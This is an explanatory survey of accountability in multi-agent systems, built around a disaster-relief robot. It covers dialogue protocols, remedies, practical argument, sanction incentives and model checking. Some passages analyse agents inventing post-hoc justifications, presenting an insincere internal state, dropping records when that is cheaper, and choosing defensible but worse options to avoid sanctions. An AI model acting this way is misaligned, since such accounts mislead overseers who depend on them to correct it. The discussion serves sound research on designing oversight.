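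S1 and the operator resolved their dispute because each put forward the relevant facts. *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) studies what happens when agents choose what to reveal. It defines simple protocols for seeking information, joint inquiry and persuasion. In each, one agent asserts something, and the other accepts it if it can and otherwise demands the supporting argument. The agents assert only what they can support with an acceptable argument, and accept only what survives the counterarguments they know of.

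Even such agents can agree on a conclusion that their combined knowledge would refute. The mapping drone that crashed in the cold could be involved in a case like the one in the proof. The drone knows that its battery was 80 per cent full, that this is normally enough, and that the temperature was −5 °C. The supervisor knows that 80 per cent is not enough at −5 °C, but does not know how cold it was. If the drone claims that it was fit to fly and cites the battery level, the supervisor will accept the claim. Neither has lied, but the drone left out the temperature because it did not realise that it mattered.

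The order of arguments can also change the outcome. Parsons and colleagues construct a case in which an agent has two arguments for the same conclusion. If it presents the first, the other agent accepts the conclusion. If it starts with the second, it gives the other agent what it needs to attack both, and adding the first argument later does not help.

One can regard this dependence on order as an opportunity for skilful debaters or as a defect. Parsons and colleagues compare the second view with auction design, where the result should depend on how much the bidders value an item and not on the order of their bids. For accountability, treating it as a defect is preferable because an account-taker wants to learn what happened, and an agent should not escape criticism by presenting its reasons in a clever order.

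Parsons and colleagues prove that the order makes no difference exactly when the agents accept the conclusions that their combined knowledge supports. The simplest way to ensure this is for both agents to disclose everything they know, but this is inefficient and would defeat the purpose of limiting the scope of questions to protect privacy. A less drastic solution is to require agents to answer a demand for reasons with every argument they have for the statement. This would still not be enough in the drone example, because the temperature was not part of any of the drone's arguments. The supervisor would have to ask about the flight conditions.

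Fan and Toni give a different kind of guarantee for dialogues in which two agents contribute rules, assumptions and statements of what contradicts an assumption. One function determines which moves are legal at each point, and another checks whether the dialogue has the required properties. In the basic case, the agents pursue one line of defence at a time, and the side defending the original claim has the last word and does not rely on any assumption that it attacks elsewhere. Fan and Toni prove that the claim then belongs to the grounded extension of the arguments the agents have built together, with similar results for less cautious criteria.

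This guarantee covers only what the agents have said. Fan and Toni note that agents may make up rules, and their theorem also holds when both agents accept a poor rule. In their version of *Twelve Angry Men*, one juror says that nobody can believe the first witness, because the second witness contradicts that testimony. The jurors then agree that nobody can believe the second witness either, because of poor eyesight. The resulting framework accepts both points, along with the claim that the boy is innocent. But if the second witness is not believable, the contradiction is a weak reason to reject the first. If the rule required the second witness to be believable, the first witness's testimony would stand, and the argument for the boy's innocence would fail. The theorem holds with either rule, because it concerns only what follows from the rules the jurors stated.

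Dialogue alone cannot expose a determined liar. McBurney and Parsons discuss Yuri Nosenko, who defected to the United States in 1964 and said he worked for the KGB. He claimed to have seen its files on Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, and denied any Soviet role in the killing. The CIA alternately treated him well and interrogated him in solitary confinement, and officially accepted him as genuine only in 1969. A former CIA officer who had worked on the case still disputed this in a 2007 book. The CIA also had to decide what to let the KGB think the CIA believed, so its behaviour toward Nosenko may not have revealed its real opinion. Likewise, an operator who concedes a statement will stand by it in the inquiry but may privately doubt it.

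Software adds to the problem. According to McBurney and Parsons, Michael Wooldridge showed that a sufficiently clever agent can always present an insincere picture of its internal state to an outside observer. The operator therefore needs evidence from outside the dialogue, such as C3's log.

### Dialogues for explanation

McBurney and Parsons propose "Explanation-Question-Response" dialogues, in which one party offers an explanation and the other asks questions to clarify it, bring out its hidden assumptions and consequences, and expose contradictions. They don't address how a system produces the explanation, and they sketch the approach without giving a finished protocol.

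They base the idea that explanations resemble arguments partly on a study by Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar, and concede that its evidence is limited. It covered 30 explanations, all from a single conversation between people. Such a study can show how people explain things to each other, but not whether an operator would understand S1 better after a dialogue of this kind. To find that out, researchers would have to let some operators question the agent and others only read its log, then test both groups on new cases.

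Research on BDI agents is closer to what S1 would need. It includes Winikoff's "why" questions and a dialogue by Louise Dennis and Nir Oren in which a person and an agent gradually reveal their versions of events until they find where the two differ. Cranefield and Oren consider this research a good starting point. An inquiry would also need a way to settle which version is right and whether the agent's conduct was justified.

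Joris Hulstijn would start the dialogue much earlier. In "Accountability by Dialogue", an abstract in the workshop volume *Computational Accountability and Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio, 2017), he proposes tools that help people negotiate how a company may use their data. An infrastructure would then monitor that use, detect possible breaches of contract, and let users challenge the company. He argues that informed consent does not work in practice and that regulators have little capacity. Applied to S1, this would mean that the operator and the robot's supplier negotiate the scope of questions before the first mission.

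These designs also differ in how a speaker can avoid giving a substantive answer:

| Design | Main purpose | What supports it | How a speaker can avoid an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traum and Allen | Coherent conversation | A working dialogue system | By stating that it cannot answer |
| Parsons and colleagues | Seeking information, inquiry and persuasion | Proofs about outcomes | By replying that it cannot answer, which the other agent may not challenge |
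| Fan and Toni | Testing whether a claim is acceptable | Proofs of soundness | By passing, even if it has something to contribute |
| McBurney and Parsons | Testing explanations | A sketch and examples | Not specified |
| Seven-move protocol | Holding an agent to account | An illustration only | By replying "no answer", which must agree with the trace |

Passing suits a debate in which each side is responsible for its own case. But if S1 could pass whenever the operator asked a question, it would have no duty to answer.

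### Judgment and remedies

In Cranefield and Oren's process, an operator who has heard enough first decides whether the account-giver is liable for the poor performance and, if so, whether to impose a sanction. The operator then decides which remedies the situation requires, even if nobody is liable. Earlier judgments should also inform the decision, so that agents in similar situations can expect similar treatment.

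Cranefield and Oren take four kinds of remedy from research on how citizens hold public services to account. Applied to the late delivery, they are:

- **Redress:** The operator sends the large delivery drone A1 to bring the supplies to the wounded.
- **Sanctions:** S1 complied with its rule, so the operator has no reason to impose one.
- **Compensation:** The story mentions none. S1 has no money of its own, so an organisation or insurer would have to pay the wounded.
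- **A guarantee of non-repetition:** The operator lowers the map threshold for all robots.

The first three address the harm or those responsible for it, while the new threshold applies to future missions. If the threshold only permits robots to request flights, it guarantees nothing. To make it a guarantee, the operator also needs the power to change the robots' norms. If some of the robots belong to other organisations, those organisations may have to agree. McBurney and Parsons note that between people, an utterance about an action often creates a commitment only once the recipient accepts it. An emergency operator could hardly wait for every robot to accept, so the organisations would have to agree to such changes in advance.

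A remedy that applies to everyone can burden agents that never had the problem. Cranefield and Oren compare this with universities, where staff complain that they have to provide more and more documentation because nobody trusts them to follow procedures. After the drone crashes in the cold, the operator sends every drone a battery curve that takes temperature into account and requires all of them to use it. Cranefield and Oren concede that perhaps only the drones from warmer countries needed this. A more targeted norm would require the new check only of drones whose existing check ignores temperature. But the operator would first have to inspect each drone's check, which may take more work than changing them all.

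### A remedy that grounds the drones

Another remedy from this inquiry was an order to postpone the mapping drones' maintenance. The delay later grounded several of them, and when the supervisor investigated the failures, the operator became the account-giver.

This remedy and the lower map threshold also add to each other's effects. A fresh map used to prevent the robots that shared it from requesting another flight over the same area for a day. The new threshold reduces this to an hour, so they can request up to 24 flights a day per area instead of one. In the story, the failures come from the postponed maintenance, and the number of extra flights the robots requested is not given. But an operator who considered each remedy separately could easily underestimate the load on the drones.

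In the protocol above, the operator gives the judgment only after closing the inquiry, when nobody can challenge it. It would be better for the operator to propose the remedies before closing. The proposal would enter the operator's commitment store, and a drone that knew its maintenance schedule could object:

1. The operator proposes to postpone maintenance for a week.
2. A mapping drone challenges this, because its rotors are due for inspection in two days.
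3. The operator must answer the objection or withdraw the proposal.

This would help only if the drone knew about the risk. Otherwise someone else has to make the challenge, such as the maintenance technician whom operators must consult under the supervisor's new norm. That norm also has a drawback, because the operator may have to wait for the technician in an emergency.

### What-if questions and best practice

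The operator might also have discovered the problem by asking what would happen if the drones skipped a week of maintenance. Cranefield and Oren believe that inquiries need such counterfactual questions as well as "why" questions. They suggest letting the account-taker vary the agent's knowledge, its model of the task, its way of reasoning and its norms.

Some of these questions concern only the agent. The operator could find out what S1 would have done under a one-hour threshold by having it repeat its choice with that threshold and the facts, plans and selection rules it had at 09:00. With a copy of S1's program, the operator can also check the answer independently.

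Other questions also concern the world. Whether the supplies would have arrived earlier depends on when the obstacle appeared, how soon a drone could have flown and how long the alternative route was. The test for valid replies cannot settle such questions, because it compares the reply with a record of what actually happened. S1 could only give an estimate, and it should state its assumptions so that the operator can challenge each one. If the answer depends on how quickly rotors wear out, the operator has to ask someone who knows.

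Any task can fail through bad luck, and if an agent could always blame chance, accountability would achieve little. Cranefield and Oren observe that human institutions deal with this by settling on acceptable levels of risk and appealing to best practice. For instance, a city council may maintain its storm drains to cope with a once-in-20-years storm but not a once-in-a-century one. After a flood, it can defend this decision more easily if other cities follow the same standard.

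Drains that meet the standard will still sometimes fail. If each year has a 5 per cent chance of rain that exceeds their capacity, the chance of at least one such year in 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A flood alone is therefore weak evidence that the council did something wrong.

S1 could similarly argue that relying on a two-hour-old map was best practice. Cranefield and Oren leave open how to represent such a claim. If best practice is only a set of norms, S1 can cite its rule but cannot answer if the operator asks why the rule is good. If it also includes the evidence for those norms, the operator can dispute whether that evidence applies. A threshold of one day may be sensible in ordinary conditions but not after an earthquake, when aftershocks can block a road within minutes.

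They also do not know how to model the way best practice becomes established and changes. The operator's judgment may contribute to such a change if other relief operations adopt the one-hour threshold. To judge S1 fairly, the operator would have to apply the standard in force when S1 made its decision, so the record has to include the dates on which norms changed. To defend the old threshold as the council defends its drains, S1 would need an estimate of how often a map of a given age misses an obstacle, which nobody in the story has.

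## Choosing actions when an account may be demanded

The operator's inquiry began after the late delivery, but S1 could have prepared for it at 09:00, when it was still choosing between the direct route, the detour and a mapping flight. It would have needed to compare these options in a way it could later explain. Its designers would also have had to decide how much the possibility of an inquiry should influence the choice.

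### A scheme for arguing about actions

Philosophers traditionally represent reasoning about action as a practical syllogism. For example, someone has to be in London at 4.15, and the 2.30 train arrives in time, so they should take the 2.30. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, point out that one can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. There may be another way to get there, the trip may prevent something more important, or it may have side effects bad enough to justify giving up the goal.

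They therefore treat an argument for an action as a presumption, which stands until somebody raises a critical question that its proponent cannot answer. Their scheme has five elements: the current circumstances R, the action A, the new circumstances S, the goal G and the value V. The argument requires four statements to be true:

- R is the case.
- apply(A, R, S), which means that performing A in R leads to S.
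- S ⊨ G, which means that the goal G is true in S.
- value(G) = ⟨V, +⟩, which means that G promotes V.

Separating S, G and V makes it easier to find alternatives. Suppose somebody in Liverpool takes a train to London to say goodbye to a friend who is moving to Australia. If all that matters is being in London on time, they could drive. If the goal is to see the friend, they could meet at Heathrow Airport instead. If the trip is for friendship, a phone call and an apology may be enough.

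Atkinson and colleagues derive 16 critical questions from the scheme. Here is how some of them apply to S1's options, as an illustration:

| Option | Goal | Value | Critical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the direct route | Supplies arrive as early as possible | Prompt supply | Does the action have a side effect that demotes another value? Yes, it blocks C3's rescue |
| Take the detour at once | C3 can continue its work | Rescue | Does the action have the stated result? Yes, but supplies arrive on time only if the detour is clear |
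| Request a mapping flight first | S1 avoids unmapped obstacles | Reliability | Is there another way to achieve the goal? Perhaps a robot already on the detour could report on it |

Atkinson and colleagues choose between such arguments by ranking the values they promote. An attack fails if the argument it targets promotes a higher-ranking value than the attacking argument. If rescue ranks above prompt supply, the objection about C3 defeats the argument for the direct route. If prompt supply ranks higher, S1 may keep to the direct route even though it blocks C3.

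They also sketch how a BDI agent could use the scheme. For each value, the agent has a function that returns a number between −1 and 1 for how much satisfying a desire promotes or demotes that value. The agent builds arguments for its options, looks for attacks on those arguments, and adopts the actions whose arguments survive under its ranking of values.

In their example, three agents discuss a patient at risk of blood clots. Kay proposes doing nothing, which is the cheapest option, and assumes the patient's platelet adhesion is low. Jay knows it is high and proposes aspirin. Kay objects that the patient has a history of gastritis, so aspirin could cause dangerous acidity if no proton pump inhibitor (a drug that reduces stomach acid) is available. The accepted arguments now rule out both doing nothing and giving aspirin, without supporting another treatment. But El believes an inhibitor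 is available. If El says so, Kay's objection fails and aspirin is acceptable again. A record of these arguments would show whose information the decision depended on.

The agents are part of a worked example, while the two programs that Atkinson and colleagues implemented mediate discussions between people. The first, written in Java, required users to know the underlying theory, and uncooperative users could obstruct the discussion with legal but unhelpful moves. The second is a web forum that avoids these problems by leading users through a fixed series of questions.

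The scheme suits accountability because it has the same form whether someone is choosing an action or justifying a past one. S1 could store its argument for the detour at 09:00 and present it to the operator in the afternoon. The operator could then dispute one element at a time. The operator can check C3's log to settle whether C3 was on the direct route, and has the authority to say whether rescue should outrank delivery.

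However, the same feature makes it easy to invent a justification. If S1 had taken the detour because that route was easier on its motors, it could still present the argument about C3 afterwards, and that argument would be just as good. The operator would need the trace to find out which argument S1 used when it decided.

### Is the action permitted?

None of the 16 questions concerns permission. One is whether the action is possible, and S1 could have sent a request for a mapping flight. A designer who wants norms to affect the choice has to add them, and can do so in several ways.

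The simplest method is to remove forbidden actions from the agent's options. A BDI agent can do this by making permission a precondition of the plan. S1 then never breaks the rule about mapping flights, even when breaking it could save a life. S1 must also record the removal in its trace.

Another way is to treat compliance as a value. Requesting a flight without permission would promote reliability but demote compliance, so S1 would do so only if it ranked reliability above compliance. This allows justified violations, and the operator can later examine the ranking that led to one. But S1 may also break a rule that its designers never meant it to weigh against anything else.

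A designer can also add "Is the action permitted?" as a seventeenth critical question, and let S1 argue about the answer with the methods for conflicting norms. If S1 had an authorisation from the operator, it could use that authorisation to undercut the prohibition. This approach is the most flexible, but S1 has to resolve the dispute about the norm before it can act.

Obligations also affect which plans are acceptable. Suppose S1 has 15 minutes to answer a question, and one possible route goes through a valley where it has no radio contact for 20 minutes. If the operator sends a question in the first five minutes, S1 will miss the deadline. Each step is permitted and nobody has asked anything yet, so S1 would detect the problem only if it checked the whole plan against questions that might arrive. A planning rule could limit S1's time out of contact to 15 minutes minus the time it needs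 to prepare an answer.

### From accountability to goals

An agent also needs goals that make it ask for accounts, provide them and act on them. In *Accountability and Agents for Engineering Business Processes*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues propose a programming pattern in which an agent acts with the aim of preparing its account. When the agent takes on a responsibility, it adopts one plan for fulfilling the resulting obligation and another for failing to do so, which includes sending an explanation to the account-taker.

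They apply the pattern to customer support. An account manager passes a difficult problem to first-level support, which may pass it to second-level support and finally to a software developer. In an ordinary process model, one party's failure to answer may leave the others waiting indefinitely. With the pattern, a party that fails to answer has to explain why, and the waiting party can look for another solution.

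In their 2022 paper, Baldoni and colleagues link accountability to goals more generally. They announce six schemes but define five rules. As before, A(x, y, r, u) means that x is accountable to y for u once r holds. G(x, p, s, f) is a goal of agent x with precondition p, success condition s and failure condition f, and ũ is an account of u. The Be-Accountable rule, for example, is

Aᴱ(x, y, r, u) ⇒ Gᴬ(x, p, ũ, f)

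The superscript E means that y has asked for an account, and the superscript A means that the goal is active. In words, when y asks x about u, x adopts the goal of producing an account of u. These are all five rules:

| Rule | Situation | Goal that becomes active |
|---|---|---|
| Be-Accountable | y has asked x for an account of u | x produces the account |
| Auditing | y needs the account for a goal of its own and is entitled to ask | y requests the account |
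| Activate | y needs the account but is not yet entitled to ask, because r does not hold | y brings about r |
| Alert | x has failed to achieve u | x produces an account of the failure |
| Treatment | An account is available | y deals with what it reports |

Baldoni and colleagues turned each rule into a template for the JaCaMo platform and used these templates to program agents in several scenarios. One is set in the bakery from their earlier example. Sheila has to price the bread according to the type of flour, which she does not know. She needs the owner's authorisation to ask Bart, the baker, so she obtains it (Activate) and then asks him (Auditing). Bart adopts the goal of answering her (Be-Accountable). If he does not know the type either, he asks Mike, who kneaded the dough (Auditing again).

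The remaining rules deal with failures. If the oven breaks, Bart reports this to Harold, the owner, who schedules a repair. *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed using accountability to pass on information that agents need to recover from disruptions. The 2022 paper adds a proof that, in a properly designed organisation, the agent in charge of the recovery has access to an account of the disruption.

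The implementation shows that programmers can build accountable behaviour from a few reusable templates. Testing whether agents with these rules recover from failures more often would require comparing them with agents that lack the rules.

Under the Alert rule, S1 would have told the operator about the delay without an inquiry. But in the template, the agent itself marks its goal as failed, and S1 might never do so if it kept trying to get past the obstacle for hours. The designer can avoid this problem by making the missed deadline the condition for requesting an account, so that the organisation issues the request automatically.

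All these rules govern how agents ask for, provide and use accounts. They don't determine whether S1 should take a different route, or keep better records, because it may have to account for its choice.

### Accountability as a cost

An agent can let accountability influence its choice by subtracting each option's expected sanction from its utility and choosing the option with the highest result.

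The following numbers are an illustration. Keeping detailed records costs S1 0.5 units per mission, for instance in battery power and storage. If the mission fails, the chance that the operator asks for an account is 0.9. The sanction is then 10 if S1 has no records and 2 if it has them. If f is the chance of failure, the expected costs are:

- without records: f × 0.9 × 10 = 9f
- with records: 0.5 + f × 0.9 × 2 = 0.5 + 1.8f

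| Chance of failure | Cost without records | Cost with records | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.86 | Keep records |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.59 | Keep none |

The two costs are equal when 7.2f = 0.5, which is a failure chance of about 0.07. Below that, an agent that only minimises its costs will stop keeping records. But a failure nobody expected is often the one the operator most needs to understand. S1 had no reason to expect an obstacle on the detour, so it might well have considered its mission safe enough to do without records.

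S1 also has to estimate f. If it believes f is 0.05 when the true value is 0.2, it will keep no records and incur an expected cost of 1.8 instead of 0.86. The calculation also includes only the benefit to S1, so it leaves out the benefit of the operator using S1's answers to change a rule for every robot. Cranefield and Oren suggest that agents could use reinforcement learning to estimate the later benefits of keeping records, but they leave this as a research problem.

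A higher sanction for missing records would make S1 keep them in more cases, but no finite sanction is enough for every failure chance above zero. The sanction would have to exceed 13.1 at a failure chance of 0.05 and about 557 at 0.001.

Inspecting some successful missions too would be better. Suppose the operator imposes a sanction of 8 whenever an inspection finds no records after a successful mission. If the operator inspects more than one in 16 successful missions, S1 does better by keeping records, whatever the chance of failure. The incentive then depends less on S1's own estimate of that chance, though S1 must still know how likely an inspection is.

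### Accountability as a constraint

The alternative is to require S1 to keep records on every mission and let it minimise its costs only among plans that include them. In the example with a failure chance of 0.05, this adds 0.14 units to S1's costs per mission. Over 100 missions, that adds 14 units, and the operator has records of every mission.

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, argue for explicit constraints with the example of a hospital robot that looks after up to three patients and has to decide whether to answer a request or recharge its battery. Resuscitating a patient might leave the robot with too little power to return to the charging station. If other emergencies are likely later, recharging instead of resuscitating the patient may have the higher expected utility.

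Baum and colleagues think the robot should stay with the patient. They concede that some ethicists would disagree, but argue that people who saw a robot turn away from a dying patient would not trust it. They therefore want to restrict the robot's actions with a ranked list of explicit moral principles, because adjusting its utilities would not provide a firm guarantee.

One could object that the robot should simply include the loss of trust in its utilities. Baum and colleagues accept that this might work for a complete moral agent with a consequentialist ethics, but they do not think today's machines are such agents. The example supports their case for constraints but does not measure how people's trust would change.

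An absolute constraint can also go wrong. If C3 had just enough battery power left to free a casualty, a strict duty to keep detailed records might prevent the rescue. Ranking the principles so that rescue comes above record-keeping solves this. C3 would then free the casualty and report afterwards why the records are incomplete.

Record-keeping works better as a constraint than most outcomes do, because S1 can check whether its recorder is running but cannot guarantee that the supplies will arrive on time. A constraint on lateness would have to limit the probability of a late arrival, which requires the same uncertain estimates that made the cost calculation unreliable. It is probably best to treat recording and answering as constraints, subject to a few higher-ranking duties, and to use expected costs to choose among the remaining plans.

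### Acceptable or optimal performance

An agent that expects to be held to account also needs to know how well it must perform. Cranefield and Oren argue that the standard should usually be satisficing, which means achieving an acceptable result rather than the best possible one. They connect this to Herbert Simon's view that people lack the time and mental capacity to find the best option in every case. Service-level agreements follow the same principle when they specify a minimum level of performance.

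For illustration, suppose the operator requires S1 to have at least a 90 per cent chance of delivering within three hours, and S1 has two permitted options:

| Option | Expected time | Chance of arriving within three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Detour at once | 2 hours | 92% |
| Mapping flight, then the best route | 2.5 hours | 98% |

Both options are acceptable. If S1 takes the detour and arrives late, the operator cannot fairly blame it for rejecting the safer option, because the detour's 92 per cent met the standard. S1 may not have considered the flight, since a satisficing agent can stop searching once it finds an acceptable plan. In that case, "The detour met the standard, so I looked no further" would fully explain why it did not request a flight.

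The operator can still dispute the estimate of 92 per cent. A single late delivery is only weak evidence against it, but if S1 were late on five out of 20 similar missions, the operator would have good reason to doubt it. If the estimate were correct and the missions independent, the chance of five or more late arrivals would be below 2 per cent.

Cranefield and Oren point out several difficulties with setting such standards. A task usually has more than one criterion, such as speed, safety and the use of resources, and someone has to decide how to weigh them. The two parties may also have different information. If the operator does not know how many roads are blocked, they may demand a delivery time that S1 cannot achieve. An agent may have to meet a minimum on one criterion while optimising another, for example arriving within three hours while using as little power as possible. Standards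 also have to change as conditions change, without becoming too lenient or impossible to meet. Cranefield and Oren describe satisficing in multi-agent systems as underexplored and do not propose a method for setting the thresholds.

They also assume that an inquiry starts only after a failure or a poor outcome. This saves effort, but an agent that always only just meets the standard would never have to explain why it does no better. If S1 always took two hours and 55 minutes, nobody would find out whether it could deliver in two hours. Occasional questions about successful missions would help as well, if the operator uses the answers to revise the standard and does not punish S1 for having met it.

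### Choosing what is easy to defend

People who expect to be held to account may choose what they can defend over what they think is best. According to James March and Johan Olsen, they also avoid risks, pay more attention to extraneous factors and become more cautious about change. Cranefield and Oren, who cite March and Olsen, do not expect rational agents to share these tendencies.

However, a rational agent can become defensive simply because of how the sanctions work. Suppose S1's rule for mapping flights had an exception for emergencies, which S1 must interpret itself. This constructed example compares two options:

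| Option | Chance of failure | Sanction if S1 fails and the operator asks | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the ordinary rule and take the detour | 0.2 | 0, because S1 complied | 0 |
| Use the exception and request a flight | 0.1 | 10, because S1 misjudged the emergency | 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.9 |

If S1 wants only to avoid sanctions, it will take the detour, even though this doubles the chance of failure and does nothing to protect the wounded. Its later explanation may still be true, because the map was too recent for the ordinary rule to permit a flight.

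The operator could instead impose the same sanction if S1 takes the detour while believing a flight would be safer. The expected sanction for the detour would then be 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8, and S1 would request the flight. But punishing an agent for following a rule makes the rule unreliable. It would be better to require S1 to tell the operator beforehand when it believes a rule will lead to a worse result. S1 can then follow the rule without using it as an excuse, and the operator can authorise an exception.

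The operator should also judge S1 by what S1 knew or could have found out when it decided. If S1 faces a sanction for every bad outcome, it has reason to avoid difficult missions.

An agent should give some preference to actions it can defend. Cranefield and Oren suggest that it could select plans that include logging or follow recognised best practice. The operator can check such plans more easily than an unusual plan that rests on reasons S1 cannot express. But if every robot always follows the recognised practice, nobody will gather evidence about alternatives and the practice may never improve. An operator could set aside some low-risk missions for robots to try other methods, and judge those methods by an agreed standard.

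### Agents that choose by arguing

Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and Tacla (2020), in *Argumentation-Based Agents that Explain Their Decisions*, describe a rescue robot called Bob that uses arguments to select its goals. In an ordinary BDI agent, a desire becomes an intention in a single step. Bob's goals pass through four stages:

1. In activation, Bob decides whether he has reason to adopt the goal.
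2. In evaluation, he checks whether anything makes it impossible.
3. In deliberation, he chooses between incompatible goals.
4. In checking, he makes sure that he has a plan and that the conditions for it hold.

A goal memory stores the result of each stage and the arguments for and against it, so Bob can explain what he chose and at which stage he dropped another goal.

In the worked scenario, Bob finds a 32-year-old man with an open fracture of the arm. One rule classifies a broken arm as a minor injury, for which the man should go to a shelter, but another classifies an open fracture as severe, so Bob adopts the goal of taking him to hospital. One of Bob's beliefs is that no bed is available there, but a report of a newly supplied bed supports the opposite conclusion. This conflict yields two preferred extensions, and Bob selects the one that lets him continue with his goal.

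Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues let Bob give either a complete explanation, with all the relevant arguments and attacks, or a partial one, with only the arguments he accepted. The partial explanation is shorter, but here it would omit his belief that there was no bed. If the man arrived at a full hospital, the operator would need the complete explanation to discover that Bob had contrary information and resolved the conflict in favour of his goal. The scenario illustrates the method but does not test whether people find the explanations useful.

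Raymond, Gunes and Prorok (2019), in *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction*, tested explanations with people. Their architecture, X-CORE, is for people and software agents that follow the same rules and compete for something, such as space on a road. The designer turns each rule into an argument, adds a function that checks whether an agent can use that argument in the current situation, and specifies which arguments attack which others. All the agents share the resulting framework, which Raymond and colleagues call a culture.

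In one of their rulebooks, the agent with the higher rank has right of way, but an agent on a task has priority over one that is not, whatever their ranks. Suppose agent 1 has rank 2 and is on a task, while agent 2 has rank 4 and is not. If they are about to collide, agent 2 can appeal to its rank, but agent 1 replies that it is on a task. Agent 2 has no further argument and gives way. The explanation always includes the winning argument from their exchange, and a contrastive explanation also includes a losing one.

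The check on each argument uses only what the agent itself knows. An agent that wrongly believes it is on a task could therefore win the right of way and sincerely give a false reason. To hold the agent accountable, someone would have to compare its claim with an independent record of tasks.

Raymond and colleagues tested the architecture with a computer game called Busy Barracks. The player crosses a grid shared with eight software agents, four of which have priority over the player. The player starts with 50 units of fuel and loses one for each move or wait, five for each collision and one for every ten seconds. The score is the fuel left at the end. The software agents always apply the rules correctly, so the player has to work out who should give way.

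The 35 participants were students and staff at a university. Each received a rulebook with two, four or nine rules and played two rounds with it, one with explanations and one without. About half played the round with explanations first. Each explanation was a hint that contained the winning argument and an argument it had defeated.

The hints improved scores more for players with nine rules than for those with two (p = 0.0004) or four (p = 0.015). The reduction in collisions followed the same pattern. Players with nine rules scored higher with hints (p = 0.019), but those with two rules scored higher without them (p = 0.03). Six of the 11 players in the two-rule group said the hints were not useful. An agent that explains every simple choice may therefore distract people more than it helps them.

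The evidence on speed is weaker. The time saved by the hints did not differ significantly across the three groups (p = 0.16). Only a direct comparison between the groups with two and nine rules showed a significant difference (p = 0.04). Each group had 11 or 12 people, so a larger study would be needed to establish how complex the rules must be before explanations help.

The game tested whether reasons help people coordinate with agents, not how people judge an account after something has gone wrong. The hints came from arguments the software had already resolved correctly, so players could follow them without checking the rules, but an operator who questions S1 has to consider that its reasons may be false or incomplete. The study also could not show whether an agent would choose differently if it expected to be held to account, because the agents in the game faced no sanctions and picked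 at random among their available arguments.

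## Checking that the agent behaves appropriately

In Busy Barracks, the designers could rely on the software agents to apply the rules correctly. S1's designers cannot assume this, so they have to check it, preferably before the first mission. According to Cranefield and Oren, Michael Winikoff names verification and validation as one of three prerequisites for trusting an autonomous system. The others are that it can explain harmful decisions and that people have some form of recourse.

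Verification checks whether an agent meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is right. In the earthquake scenario, S1 would have passed verification because it exactly followed its rule for mapping flights. Only validation could have revealed the fault, which was the rule's one-day threshold.

A designer of an accountable agent would want to verify at least four properties:

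- Every question in scope gets a valid reply before the deadline.
- Every reply agrees with the trace.
- The agent never does anything that its accepted obligations rule out.
- Every inquiry comes to an end.

### A deadline that S1 can miss

Temporal logic can express such properties precisely. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, such as □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". With S1's 15-minute deadline, the first property becomes

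□(ask(q) ∧ in_scope(q) → ◇<15 valid_reply(q))

The formula requires S1 to give a valid reply less than 15 minutes after the operator asks any question in scope. Without the time limit, S1 could satisfy the formula by answering a year later. The formula is stricter than the norm it formalizes, because a single missed deadline makes it false.

A model checker is a program that explores every possible run of a model. It either confirms that a property holds in all of them or returns a counterexample, which is a run that breaks the property. For illustration, suppose S1 reads its messages only after finishing a movement plan. The longest plan takes 20 minutes, preparing an answer takes one minute, and a question can arrive at any time. A model checker could return this counterexample:

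| Minute | Event | Time left to reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S1 starts a 20-minute movement plan | No question yet |
| 1 | The operator asks a question in scope | 15 minutes |
| 16 | The deadline passes while S1 is still driving | None |

S1 would reply at minute 21, which is too late for questions asked in the first six minutes of the plan but on time for later ones. Ordinary testing could easily miss the late replies. If a tester asked one question at a random time during each of three such plans, the chance that S1 would answer all three on time is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent.

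One repair is for S1 to stop and answer as soon as a question arrives, but it might then stop in a narrow passage that C3 needs for a rescue. If S1 also has a norm against stopping on a rescue route, the model checker will find a run that breaks this norm. S1 could instead drive to the end of the passage and answer there. This satisfies both norms if S1 can get through every passage in less than 14 minutes.

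If a passage takes 16 minutes, S1 must either be able to answer while driving or avoid that passage. The designer could also add an exception for rescue routes to the formula. This would make the proof succeed, but it would reduce what S1 owes the operator, so the operator should have to approve the exception.

If the operator sends 15 questions at once, even an idle S1 cannot meet every deadline, because it would finish the last answer exactly when the deadline passes. The designer therefore has to assume a limit on the number of open questions, and the proof holds only while the operator stays within that limit.

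### Model checking the agent's own program

Designers often write a simplified model of an agent for a model checker, and may make mistakes when they do. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) avoids this step for agents written in BDI languages such as Gwendolen. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation, and that it does this beforehand, so the check does not slow the agent down.

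*Model Checking AORTA* (2015), which concerns agents that reason about their organisation, describes how AJPF works:

1. AJPF runs the agents in a special version of the Java virtual machine. At each step, a controller checks whether the system has reached an end state and otherwise decides which agent acts next.
2. If several agents could act, the checker follows one possibility to its end, backtracks and tries the next.
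3. When it reaches a state it has already seen, it does not explore that state again.
4. Meanwhile, another component checks whether the run satisfies the property.

The property language in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) includes □ and ◇, but neither operator can express a time limit in minutes. To check a time limit, a designer can give each open question a countdown and verify that none reaches zero before S1 replies.

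The countdown helps only if driving takes time in the model. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) notes that Gwendolen, like most BDI languages, represents the duration of actions only to a limited extent. If the designer modelled the 20-minute drive as an instantaneous step, the checker would find no missed deadline in the model, but the real robot could still miss one.

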